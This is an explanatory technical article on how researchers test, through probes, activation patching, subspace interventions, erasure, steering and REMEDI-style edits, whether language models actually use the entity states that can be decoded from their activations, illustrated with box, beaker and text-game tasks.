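# Causal tests of whether language models use the entity states that can be decoded from them

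## Reading an entity's state from a language model's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Good predictions often depend on the current state of the people and objects in the text, such as which room a character is in, what a box holds, or whether a door is locked. Researchers can often read this information with a simple classifier from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers need to change the activations and see how the output changes.

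A short text shows what there is to read:

> The peach is in Box 1 and the jar is in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1. Move the jar from Box 2 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The right continuation names the watch and the jar. No single sentence gives that answer, and the peach is no longer part of it, though the text mentions the peach with Box 1 twice. An entity state is the set of properties and relations that an entity has at a given point in a text. Box 1's state changes from containing the peach to containing the watch and the jar.

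A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and others, and adds it to the vector there. This running vector is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. In most current models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the final "the" can reflect all three operations and their order, while the activation at the first "peach" cannot reflect the peach's later removal. The model predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last token.

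A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. To build one for the question "is the watch in Box 1?", they run the model on many texts, save the activation *h* at a chosen token and layer, label each activation with the true answer, and fit the classifier to these pairs. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes *Ah + b* to get one score per possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe does well on new texts, the state is decodable. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trained a hundred such probes on the final "the" of texts like the one above, one for each object that could be in the box. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes were right close to 90% of the time in CodeLlama-13B, an open model, compared with about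 50% for guessing.

A state can be decodable from a model's activations without the model using it. A model uses a represented state if changing the representation changes the output in the way the new content predicts. For example, if someone could overwrite "the watch is in Box 1" with "the watch is nowhere", a model that uses this state should stop naming the watch.

### The test beds

Most of the experiments use a few small worlds in which the true state is known at every step. The box example follows the program-generated task in Kim and Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). The task has seven boxes, each holding at most three objects drawn from a hundred everyday nouns, and up to twelve operations that put, remove or move objects. After each operation, the model has to complete "Box N contains" for every box. Kim and Schuster left out any operation that empties a box,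 since a word such as "empty" would let the model answer without using the earlier text.

In Alchemy, the entities are seven beakers of coloured liquid. The text first lists what each beaker holds, then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player walks through rooms, opens chests and unlocks doors. Its engine keeps a full list of what is true, so a researcher can label every fact as true, false or, where the player has not yet looked, unknown. In the bAbI stories, which are simpler still, people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down.

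Procedural texts, such as recipes and descriptions of natural processes, are closer to ordinary writing. The best-known collection, ProPara, tracks which entities exist and where they are as a paragraph describes a process. In photosynthesis, for example, water enters at the roots, reaches the leaf and ceases to exist as water. Because the wording is natural, however, a model can use common knowledge instead of tracking the entities. As Kim and Schuster point out, eggs in a recipe often end up in a bowl, and a model may have learned that without following the recipe.

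This problem affected an influential early probing result. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained linear probes on BART and T5 and counted an entity as correct only if the probe got every fact about it right. On T5, the probe succeeded for 75.5% of the beakers in Alchemy and 96.9% of the entities in TextWorld. But an Alchemy instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so always guessing the initial state scores 62.7%, as Li and colleagues reported. Kim and Schuster reanalyzed the Alchemy result and found that 87.6% of the cases were beakers that were unchanged or had ended up empty. The probe was right on 86.8% of these. On the remaining 12.4%, where the answer depends on combining the initial state with later instructions, it was right 3.1% of the time. The overall Alchemy accuracy is therefore hardly evidence that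 the states of changed beakers could be decoded.

### How well current models track entities

In 2023 it was unclear how much language models tracked the states of entities. Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents of a box, and that only the GPT-3.5 models they tested did better. After seven operations on the same box, the best of these named its contents correctly in just over a quarter of cases.

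Language models no longer have difficulty tracking objects in short stories. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave people and models stories in which objects move between places, and asked where one of them ended up. People had 40 seconds to read, and answered 75.3% of open questions and 79.3% of forced-choice questions correctly. Two open models with about 70 billion parameters had near-perfect accuracy even with four objects in four locations. A model with only 410 million parameters reached the human level when scored on which continuation it assigned a higher probability.

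Longer chains of changes are harder for models to track, and accuracy depends heavily on whether the model may write out its steps. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) listed gains, losses and transfers of points among three people and asked for one person's final score. Across 18 models, accuracy after three to seven updates was 31.7% when the model had to answer at once and 88.0% when it could work through the updates in writing. In the immediate-answer condition, Hou and colleagues gave no credit for replies with no number or more than one, and a 16-token limit often cut some models' replies short. GPT-5.2 got 56 of the 60 items right under the same rules.

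Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how many swaps among four objects a model can follow before it usually gets a moved object's location wrong. GPT-5.2 managed 4 swaps without written reasoning and at least 700 with it. Claude Opus 4.5 managed 131 without and at least 328 with, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed 46 either way. When they failed, most models could still report the last swap and could still answer if told the current state, so the failure was in updating the state. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model whose internals researchers can study, lost track after 3 swaps. Experiments on activations need that kind of access, which is one reason they mostly involve few changes and immediate answers.

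The newest models still fail when they have to get the whole state right. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could report every cell of a grid of about 250 cells after a series of operations. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of six models, fell from 95% after one operation to 13% after 64. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models could predict the response of a simulated environment, sometimes a TextWorld game, to an action. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.57%. The models averaged 43.49% when the action changed nothing and 5.1% when it also changed things not named in the action. Nearly all items in that hardest group also have long histories, so unnamed changes are probably not the only reason for the drop.

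### How a state can be decodable but unused

Even if a probe reliably reads the contents of Box 1, including after they change, there are three ways the model might not be using what the probe reads.

The probe may be computing the entity's state itself instead of reading it from the activations. Even if the activations only preserve which words occurred and in what order, a probe with enough capacity, trained on enough correct answers, could learn to apply the put, remove and move operations to those words. Its accuracy would then measure how well the probe tracks the state, rather than how well the language model does.

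The model may instead compute the state, or something close to it, as a by-product that no later step uses. Dai and Fan give an example from counting, where the running total serves as the state. They had six open models count a target symbol scattered among distractors. A linear readout of the activations came within one of the true count in 43% to 86% of trials. In four of the six models, the readout was more accurate than the model's own answers by 12 to 55 percentage points, so the activations held information about the count that did not improve the answers.

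The model may instead rely on a different copy of the fact from the one the probe reads, since the same fact can be present at many tokens and layers. In a simpler task, counting a row of identical items, Dai and Fan could read the count at the final token of the prompt in all six models. Setting the readable component there to other values left the answer unchanged almost everywhere they tried. When they shifted the count at the positions of the items themselves, from the middle layers onward, the answer changed in three of the six models. Those three models did use a count, but the first edit alone would have made it look like a by-product.

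The standard safeguard in probing addresses only the case in which the probe learns the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. They compared this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and keeps it wherever it occurs. Because the labels are random, the model cannot have encoded them, and a probe that learns them must have memorised each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

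| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes performed about equally well on the real task. But the large probe did almost as well on random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

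Li and colleagues ran a comparable check on entity states by trying to read one entity's state from the tokens of another. In Alchemy, this was barely more accurate than guessing the most common state, which suggests that the information about a beaker is in that beaker's own tokens. In TextWorld, accuracy on T5 dropped only from 94.6% to 93.2%. Every mention may carry information about the whole room, or the probe may have learned what TextWorld rooms tend to be like, and the check cannot distinguish between these explanations.

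High selectivity makes it more likely that the activation holds the property in an easily decodable form. It doesn't show whether a later layer reads the property, because an unread by-product or a redundant copy would also pass the test. The random-label control also misses some ways a probe can compute the property itself. It measures how well the probe can memorise words, but a decoder that sees a whole story can also carry information from one sentence to the next.

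*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) describes a decoder that tracks people and objects through bAbI stories with four people, three objects and six rooms. For each sentence, the decoder takes one activation from Qwen2.5-7B and estimates where each person is and who holds each object, using learned rules for how these change from one sentence to the next. It then works out where each object is from a fixed rule that a held object is where its holder is and an object nobody holds stays where it was. With activations from a middle layer, the decoder placed objects correctly 98.1% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a linear probe trained directly on object locations.

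As a control, Liu fed the same decoder the input embeddings of the current sentence, which are the vectors assigned to its words before any layer has run. These embeddings contain no information about earlier sentences, so they cannot hold the state of a football that someone picked up five sentences ago. The decoder still reached 98.5%. It could therefore do all of the tracking itself, given one sentence at a time, so the 98.1% is not evidence for or against tracking by Qwen. Liu concludes that settling the question requires causal interventions.

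### Why the difference matters

A language model agent in a text game might walk into a locked door even though a probe on its activations decodes the door's state as "locked". The agent may register the lock and try the door anyway for another reason, such as to find out what message the game returns. Alternatively, the lock may play no part in the choice of action, and the probe has either found a by-product or done the inference itself. The first explanation attributes the move to the agent's goals and the training that shaped them. Under the second, the goals may be as intended, and the fault is in how information reaches the decision. Explaining the move by what the agent believes about the door assumes that the agent uses the represented state.

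Watching the agent and questioning it afterwards do not settle which explanation is right. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, let agents carry out tasks in TextWorld and then quizzed them on the layout, where things were, and what was locked or open. GPT-5.1 completed 68.75% of its tasks and answered 50.23% of the questions correctly, but only 35.93% of those about properties such as being locked. Qwen3-32B completed only 34.38% of its tasks but answered 58.55% of the questions correctly. The scoring may explain part of this difference in quiz results, since the benchmark marks a question as unanswerable if the agent never saw the evidence, and an agent that gets less done will probably meet more of these questions. In any case, the quiz measures what an agent can report afterwards, and an agent that correctly reports a door as locked may still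 have chosen its move without using that information.

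## How activations are changed to test whether information is used

Researchers change a model's activations partway through a run in four main ways, and the later layers then continue from the changed values. They can replace an activation with one from another run, replace only part of it, erase the directions that a probe uses, or add a chosen vector. Each operation tests something different, and a positive result from one doesn't guarantee a positive result from the others.

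### Replacing a whole activation

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. Suppose the two inputs are:

> Base prompt: Box 1 contains the jar and Box 2 contains the watch. Box 1 contains the
>
> Source prompt: Box 1 contains the watch and Box 2 contains the jar. Box 1 contains the

The model should continue the base prompt with "jar" and the source prompt with "watch". The experiment takes three runs:

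1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activation h_source at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the model on the base prompt and record the output.
3. Run the model on the base prompt again, but at the chosen layer and token replace h_base with h_source.

`h_new = h_source`

If the answer moves towards "watch", the activation contains some of the information that differs between the two prompts, and the later layers use it.

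To measure how far the answer moves, researchers usually compare logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference here is the logit of "watch" minus the logit of "jar". Say it is 4 in the source run, −4 in the base run and 2 after patching. The patch has then moved it by 6, out of the 8 that separate the two runs:

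`recovered effect = (patched − base) / (source − base) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75`

A recovered effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means that the logit difference now favours "watch" as much as it does in the source run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommended the logit difference over probability, and *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) used the same normalised form to study state tracking.

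Probabilities can make equal changes in the logit difference look unequal. If "watch" and "jar" were the only options, moving the logit difference from −4 to −2 would raise the probability of "watch" from 2% to 12%, while moving it from −2 to 0 would raise it from 12% to 50%. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model tends to make all answers about equally likely, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the example, that would bring the logit difference to 0 and the recovered effect to 0.5, even though the patch had transferred nothing about the watch. A useful check is therefore whether the patch raised "watch" or only lowered "jar".

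One patch tests one place in the model, so researchers usually repeat the experiment across layers, tokens and pairs of prompts, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes. Some places give a trivial result. The last token's activation after the final layer fully determines the next word, so patching it always gives a recovered effect of 1. Patching the two object words before the first layer is the same as editing the text. Patching the places in between shows where the information is and how it gets from the object words to the answer.

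Li, Guo and Andreas used such a sweep to work out how models track a state. They trained models to predict the order of objects after a series of rearrangements, and made a second input by changing only the first rearrangement. While running a model on the changed input, they restored the original activations at one layer, from the first token up to some later one. In some models, the stretch of tokens they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with the layer's depth. They expected this from a model that combines neighbouring rearrangements, then combines the results, and so on. They found no evidence that any of the models applied the rearrangements one at a time.

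### Choosing the source input

A patch can only reveal information that differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it represents the landmark. Different source prompts likewise test different things about the boxes. The table uses the same base prompt as above, for which the right answer is "jar".

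| What changes | Source prompt | What a patch can show |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Box 1 contains the peach and Box 2 contains the watch. Box 1 contains the | If the answer becomes "peach", the activation carries the object in Box 1 |
| Order | Box 2 contains the watch and Box 1 contains the jar. Box 1 contains the | If the answer becomes "watch", the activation carries the list position of the pair in question |
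| Names | Box 3 contains the jar and Box 2 contains the watch. Box 3 contains the | If patching at "jar" stops the model answering "jar" for Box 1, that activation carries the name of the box |

When only the order changes, the boxes have the same contents in both prompts, so the correct answer is "jar" in both. Patching in an activation that encoded only the contents of Box 1 would not change the answer. If the activation instead encoded "the second pair in the list", patching it in would shift the answer toward "watch", which is in the second pair of the base prompt. The recovered effect is not useful here because the source and base runs have about the same logit difference, so researchers have to state in advance which answer each hypothesis predicts.

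Zhang and Nanda showed that the results of patching can depend heavily on which words in the prompt are changed. They studied GPT-2 small, an early open model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that copy the answer to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching missed most of these heads. When they changed the first two names, almost every variant of the method found all three.

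Some early patching experiments made the second input by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. Noise also seemed to disrupt how the model works. In GPT-2 small, the three copying heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but with noise they put 0.26 on it and 0.21 on the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended swapping words where possible, and *PatchLens* presents patching with swapped words.

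### Replacing part of an activation

A whole activation carries much more than the contents of one box. To test something more specific, researchers can replace only a subspace, a set of directions within the activation:

`h_new = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)`

For an activation of *d* numbers, *R* is a *k* × *d* matrix whose rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. Subtracting the base activation from the source activation and multiplying the difference by *R* gives *k* numbers, which measure how far the two activations differ along each row's direction. Multiplying these by *Rᵀ* gives a vector of *d* numbers, which is added to the base activation. The new activation matches the source along the *k* directions and the base along every direction at right angles to them. If *k* equals *d*, this is full patching.

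The directions need not line up with individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with only two hidden units. The network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. It adds the values of its two hidden units and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The hidden units have values (−0.34, 0.94) for the input (false, true) and (0.60, 1.28) for (true, true).

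With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, the aim is to change only the first input. Replacing the first unit gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The replacement fails because both units carry part of each input. The first input lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), and patching along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88. The network then outputs "true", as it should if the first input had changed.

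### Comparing a network with a causal model

Researchers can predict exactly how the output should change by using a causal model, a small program with named variables that might describe what the network computes. For the boxes, the program could have one variable for the contents of each box and a rule that returns the contents of the box the prompt asks about. Researchers set "contents of Box 1" to its value for the source prompt, keep everything else as in the base prompt, and run the program to get the predicted answer. They then patch the part of the network thought to hold this variable and check whether the network gives the same answer.

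Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which it does:

`accuracy = (tests where the patched network gives the causal model's answer) / (all tests)`

If the program and the network match on every possible intervention, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that correctly predicts what happens when its variables change. In practice, researchers test a sample of interventions and usually get a partial match. They also need to know how often an intervention with no effect would still match the prediction. If Box 1 holds the same object in the base and source prompts, the patched network can give the predicted answer without using the patch.

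A network can solve a task without following the proposed causal model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reports that BERT, an early language model, judged very accurately whether one sentence followed from another, but had very low interchange intervention accuracy for the proposed causal model.

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the subspace from examples. Researchers choose a layer, a token and a number of directions *k*, and start from an arbitrary *R*. For each pair of base and source inputs, the causal model supplies the answer that the patched network should give. An optimiser then adjusts *R* to make that answer more likely, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many directions to use.

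Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that takes four objects and outputs "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. For a causal model that first compares the objects in each pair, the best learned subspaces had an accuracy of 1.00, while searching through groups of neurons reached only 0.60. A rival causal model that stores the identity of the first object also solves the task, but it scored about 0.5, which is chance. These scores come from the same examples that the method learned from, so overfitting might explain part of the gap.

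Even with a perfect score, it can be unclear what the subspace represents. In a version of BERT trained on a similar sentence task, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But they could split it almost perfectly into one part for each word, so it held the two words rather than the relation between them. Similarly, a subspace that appears to hold "the watch is in Box 1" could hold the watch and the box separately, with later layers connecting them.

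The search can also find subspaces that raise interchange intervention accuracy in an untrained network. When Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance, it failed in small networks but succeeded when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Language models have thousands of dimensions per activation, so a learned subspace needs to be tested on new inputs and compared with the result from an untrained network of similar size.

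### Erasing what a probe reads

Erasure needs no second input. Researchers take the directions that a probe uses to read a property, and remove them from the activation:

`h_new = h − WᵀWh`

The rows of *W* are orthonormal and span the probe's directions. Erasure sets the activation to zero along all of them, so the probe can no longer decode the property. If the model's output then gets worse, the model may have depended on the property.

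Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether a property that is easy to decode is also important for the model's word predictions. They probed BERT's activations, taken just before it predicts a word, for six grammatical and other properties. Since one probe may not find every relevant direction, they trained a linear probe, erased its directions, and repeated this on what remained until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then compared the effect on word prediction with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions. Before erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because the word to predict was visible in the input.

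| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

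Probe accuracy didn't predict how much a property mattered for word prediction. Probes decoded the starts and ends of phrases well above the baseline, yet erasing this information left word prediction unchanged. Grammatical relations were the hardest property to decode, but erasing them harmed word prediction the most.

However, the size of that damage is misleading, because Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations to erase grammatical relations, which left the model very little to work with. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property for two of the three, including grammatical relations. They also tried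 mean projection, which uses the average activation for each label and removes only one direction per label. Erasing grammatical relations with mean projection reduced word prediction accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original drop suggested.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test for phrase boundaries, but the original result is less vulnerable to this problem. A method that removes too much should make a property look more important than it is, and the original test found that phrase boundaries had no importance. However, this result applies only to the last step before prediction, and earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries, as Elazar and colleagues note.

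Writing in a different value may be a better test than erasing the old one. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compared several methods for changing whether a subject is represented as singular or plural, again in BERT. It used separate probes to measure how thoroughly each method changed this property and how well it preserved the number of another noun. Every method traded one goal off against the other, and none was reliable in all layers. But methods that wrote in the opposite value were more reliable than erasure in every layer. The study covered only one small model and two properties, so the ranking might not hold for entity states in current models.

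### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to an activation:

`h_new = h + αv`

Steering adds *αv* to an activation, where the vector *v* is the direction of the change and the number *α* sets its strength. Researchers often compute *v* as a difference between averages. For the locked door in a text game, they could average the activations over many texts in which a door is locked and subtract the average over matching texts in which it is open. If adding *v* makes the model treat an open door as locked, then later layers respond to changes in that direction. Unlike patching, steering adds the same vector whatever the activation already contains, and *α* can make the change far larger than any difference that occurs naturally.

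Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether successful steering puts a model into the state it is normally in when it does the task. They steered Qwen to turn verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish, starting from prompts with scrambled examples. For comparison, they replaced the activations at the chosen layer and every later layer with activations from prompts with correct examples. Steering produced 54% of the effect of this replacement in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the scrambled and correct runs. When they shortened the vectors to that typical length, steering had little effect. The full-length vectors had changed the models' answers without recreating the activations that the models have when they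 do the task normally.

Shih and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a bit (0 or 1) that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had written this bit, they changed the activation to represent the opposite value, without changing the text. If the model used the edited bit, it should apply the next move to that value. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% when they edited an equal number of other directions in the activation. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit hadn't simply pushed the model towards a particular answer. However, this model was specially trained to write its states down, and other models may not store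 a state in a form that can be edited this way.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Inserting a state and removing one give different kinds of evidence. If copying an activation from the source run makes the model answer "watch" to the base prompt, it is sufficient for that answer, given everything else in the base run. If overwriting an activation in the source run stops the model from answering "watch", it is necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

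The model might store the contents of Box 1 at two tokens, with either copy enough to produce the answer. Inserting "watch" at one token would then change the answer to "watch", but erasing one copy would have no effect because the other is still there. The answer might instead require two pieces of information, such as the name of the box at one token and the object at another. Overwriting either would then prevent the correct answer, but inserting only one might have no effect.

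If erasing a state doesn't change a model's answer, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the state. The model may have stored other copies of it, and other parts of the model sometimes compensate when one part is disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Getting the predicted answer by inserting a state is also limited evidence, because the model might respond to a state in that place without normally relying on it. The evidence that a model uses a state is strongest when inserting the state produces the predicted answer and removing it takes that answer away.

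### Controls

Almost any large change to an activation will affect the output somehow. Even a successful intervention therefore needs checks that the change in the answer comes from the state itself:

- Random edits of the same size should not have the same effect. One random direction is too few, since it may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction moved the outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes a more thorough check, with 32 random directions for each real one.
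- Patching from an equivalent input should leave the answer alone. For example, a source prompt that says "The jar is in Box 1" describes the same state as "Box 1 contains the jar". Replacing an activation with itself should change nothing at all, and if it does, there is a fault in the code.
- Unrelated facts should stay intact. After an edit to Box 1, the model should still answer correctly about Box 2. The effect should also have the right direction. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires that steering towards one concept favours it over another, that steering towards the other reverses this, and that random directions do neither.
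- The output should still make sense. A model can give "watch" a higher logit than "jar" and still produce nonsense when it writes freely.

Matching the size of random edits takes some care because the size of an erasure depends on how much of the activation lies along the erased direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1/64 of a vector's length, so erasing it changes very little. A probe's direction may capture much more, and erasing it may do more damage for that reason alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends measuring the edits actually made. One result in that study had passed its main test, but the measured edits differed in size, which weakened the evidence.

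Checking that a model still works normally is also difficult. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattering the user. For each behaviour, Raj chose the strongest setting that kept drops in score on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit, then tested it on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. Some settings that met the limit still harmed abilities that the three benchmarks didn't cover, and the changes in behaviour carried over unevenly from multiple-choice questions to free writing.

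## Writing a new state into an entity's representation

After probing BART and T5, Li, Nye and Andreas tried to change how the models represented a single entity, a beaker in Alchemy, and checked whether the generated text changed to match. Later researchers made narrower edits, writing in a person's occupation, the colour of a disc or the absence of a chess piece. The clearest successes are in small models trained on a single board game.

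### Emptying a second beaker

The Alchemy experiment uses two texts that start with the same contents and then empty different beakers. In shortened form:

> Text 1: The first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 3 red, the third beaker has 1 blue. Drain 2 from the first beaker.
>
> Text 2: The first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 3 red, the third beaker has 1 blue. Drain 3 from the second beaker.

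BART and T5 each have an encoder, which reads the whole text and computes a vector for every token, and a decoder, which generates the next instruction from those vectors. The encoder reads in both directions, so the vectors at "the second beaker has 3 red" can reflect the later instruction. Both texts describe the second beaker in the same words, but an instruction to empty it follows only in text 2.

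Li, Nye and Andreas took the encoding of text 1 and replaced the vectors at the second beaker's description with those from text 2. No real text produced this mixture. If each beaker's vectors represent its current contents, the decoder now receives vectors that represent both beakers as empty, the first from text 1 and the second from text 2. Nobody can drain, pour or mix the contents of an empty beaker, so an acceptable next instruction must leave both beakers alone.

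The table shows the percentage of generated instructions that were consistent with each text, and with both.

| Model | Encoding | Consistent with text 1 | Consistent with text 2 | Consistent with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Text 1 | 96.2 | 21.6 | 20.4 |
| BART | Text 2 | 24.1 | 87.7 | 16.1 |
| BART | Mixture | 86.7 | 64.8 | 57.7 |
| T5 | Text 1 | 93.0 | 40.8 | 37.9 |
| T5 | Text 2 | 37.9 | 87.2 | 29.1 |
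| T5 | Mixture | 86.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |

The edit raised the share of instructions consistent with both beakers being empty from 20.4% with the unedited text 1 to 57.7% for BART, and from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5. The mixture made T5 avoid the second beaker almost as reliably as text 2 itself did, but the effect was clearly weaker in BART. In both models, the edit also made instructions less consistent with text 1, even though the first beaker's vectors had not changed.

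The intervention's scores are higher than the probe's, but the two aren't comparable. For T5, the linear probe got every fact in the state right 14.3% of the time in Alchemy and 53.8% of the time in TextWorld. In Alchemy, the probe had to get all seven beakers right, while a generated instruction only had to avoid two. The 14.3% also comes from human-written instructions, whereas the intervention used program-generated text, and models fine-tuned on it, so that a program could check the output. For BART, the probe scored 35.9% on program-generated text and 7.6% on human-written text.

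A linear probe may also miss information that the activations contain. When Li, Nye and Andreas trained a BART decoder to write out the final state for each of the human-written texts, it got the whole state right 53.5% of the time, but a decoder that powerful may track some of the state changes itself.

"Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models" reports the intervention only in Alchemy. Its TextWorld experiments only probe the representations, so they don't show that BART or T5 uses what a probe can decode about a chest or a locked door.

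### What replacing whole vectors cannot show

The swap replaced every vector in the second beaker's description, so it changed all the information in those vectors at once. The new vectors might represent that the second beaker is empty, that someone has drained something from it, or that the last instruction was about it. If the models had learned to avoid a beaker that the previous instruction used, any of these would produce the same result.

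A swap from a text that drains only part of the second beaker would help to separate these explanations. If the model kept using the second beaker, the effect would depend on the beaker being empty and not just on the mention of draining. A swap that changed the colour or amount would test more of the state, since "empty" only rules out some actions. Li, Nye and Andreas acknowledge that their intervention shows only a general link between the represented state and the output. It leaves open whether the models' mistakes come from errors in the represented state.

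Narrower edits can show which part of a vector matters. In the experiment that changed a bit in a sequence of states, Shih and colleagues edited only 16 of 3,584 directions, and replacing the whole vector worked no better. Editing one direction produced nearly the full effect in one version of the task, and editing two did so in the other.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether an imported vector carried the next answer as well as the state. They took a vector from a real run in which the next step led to one result, and inserted it where the current move should lead to the opposite result. In one version of the task, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the imported result in 20%. This is good evidence that the vector mostly supplied a state for the model to work from.

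An edit can produce the right output without going through the directions that researchers have identified, so the output alone does not show whether the edit used them. Shih and colleagues found a steering vector that produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new examples, although at most 13.4% of its squared length lay within the 16 identified directions.

The result of an edit also depends on which token is edited. In the boxes task, Tang and colleagues found that editing a signal for "removed" could change the answer at the object's token but was ineffective at the box's token. An edit can therefore fail even if the model uses the state, because the edit was made at the wrong entity's token.

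### Writing in a described attribute

The Alchemy swap needs a second text in which the entity is already in the desired state. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, introduced a method called REMEDI that instead starts from a description of the attribute, such as "plays the oboe":

`h_new = h_entity + W h_attr + b`

Here *h_entity* is the activation at the last token of the entity's name, and *h_attr* is the average of the model's activations over the description. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* convert *h_attr* into a change to *h_entity*. Every edit uses the same *W* and *b*, so the method can write in attributes that were absent from its training data.

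Hernandez and colleagues trained *W* and *b* to make the edit change the language model's output as intended, rather than taking *W* from a probe. They kept the model's weights fixed. Given "John went to work at" and the attribute "plays the oboe", for example, training raises the probability of "the concert hall". It also penalises changes to the model's predictions between the name and the answer. When the model already associates the entity with a different answer, an additional loss term lowers the probability of that answer.

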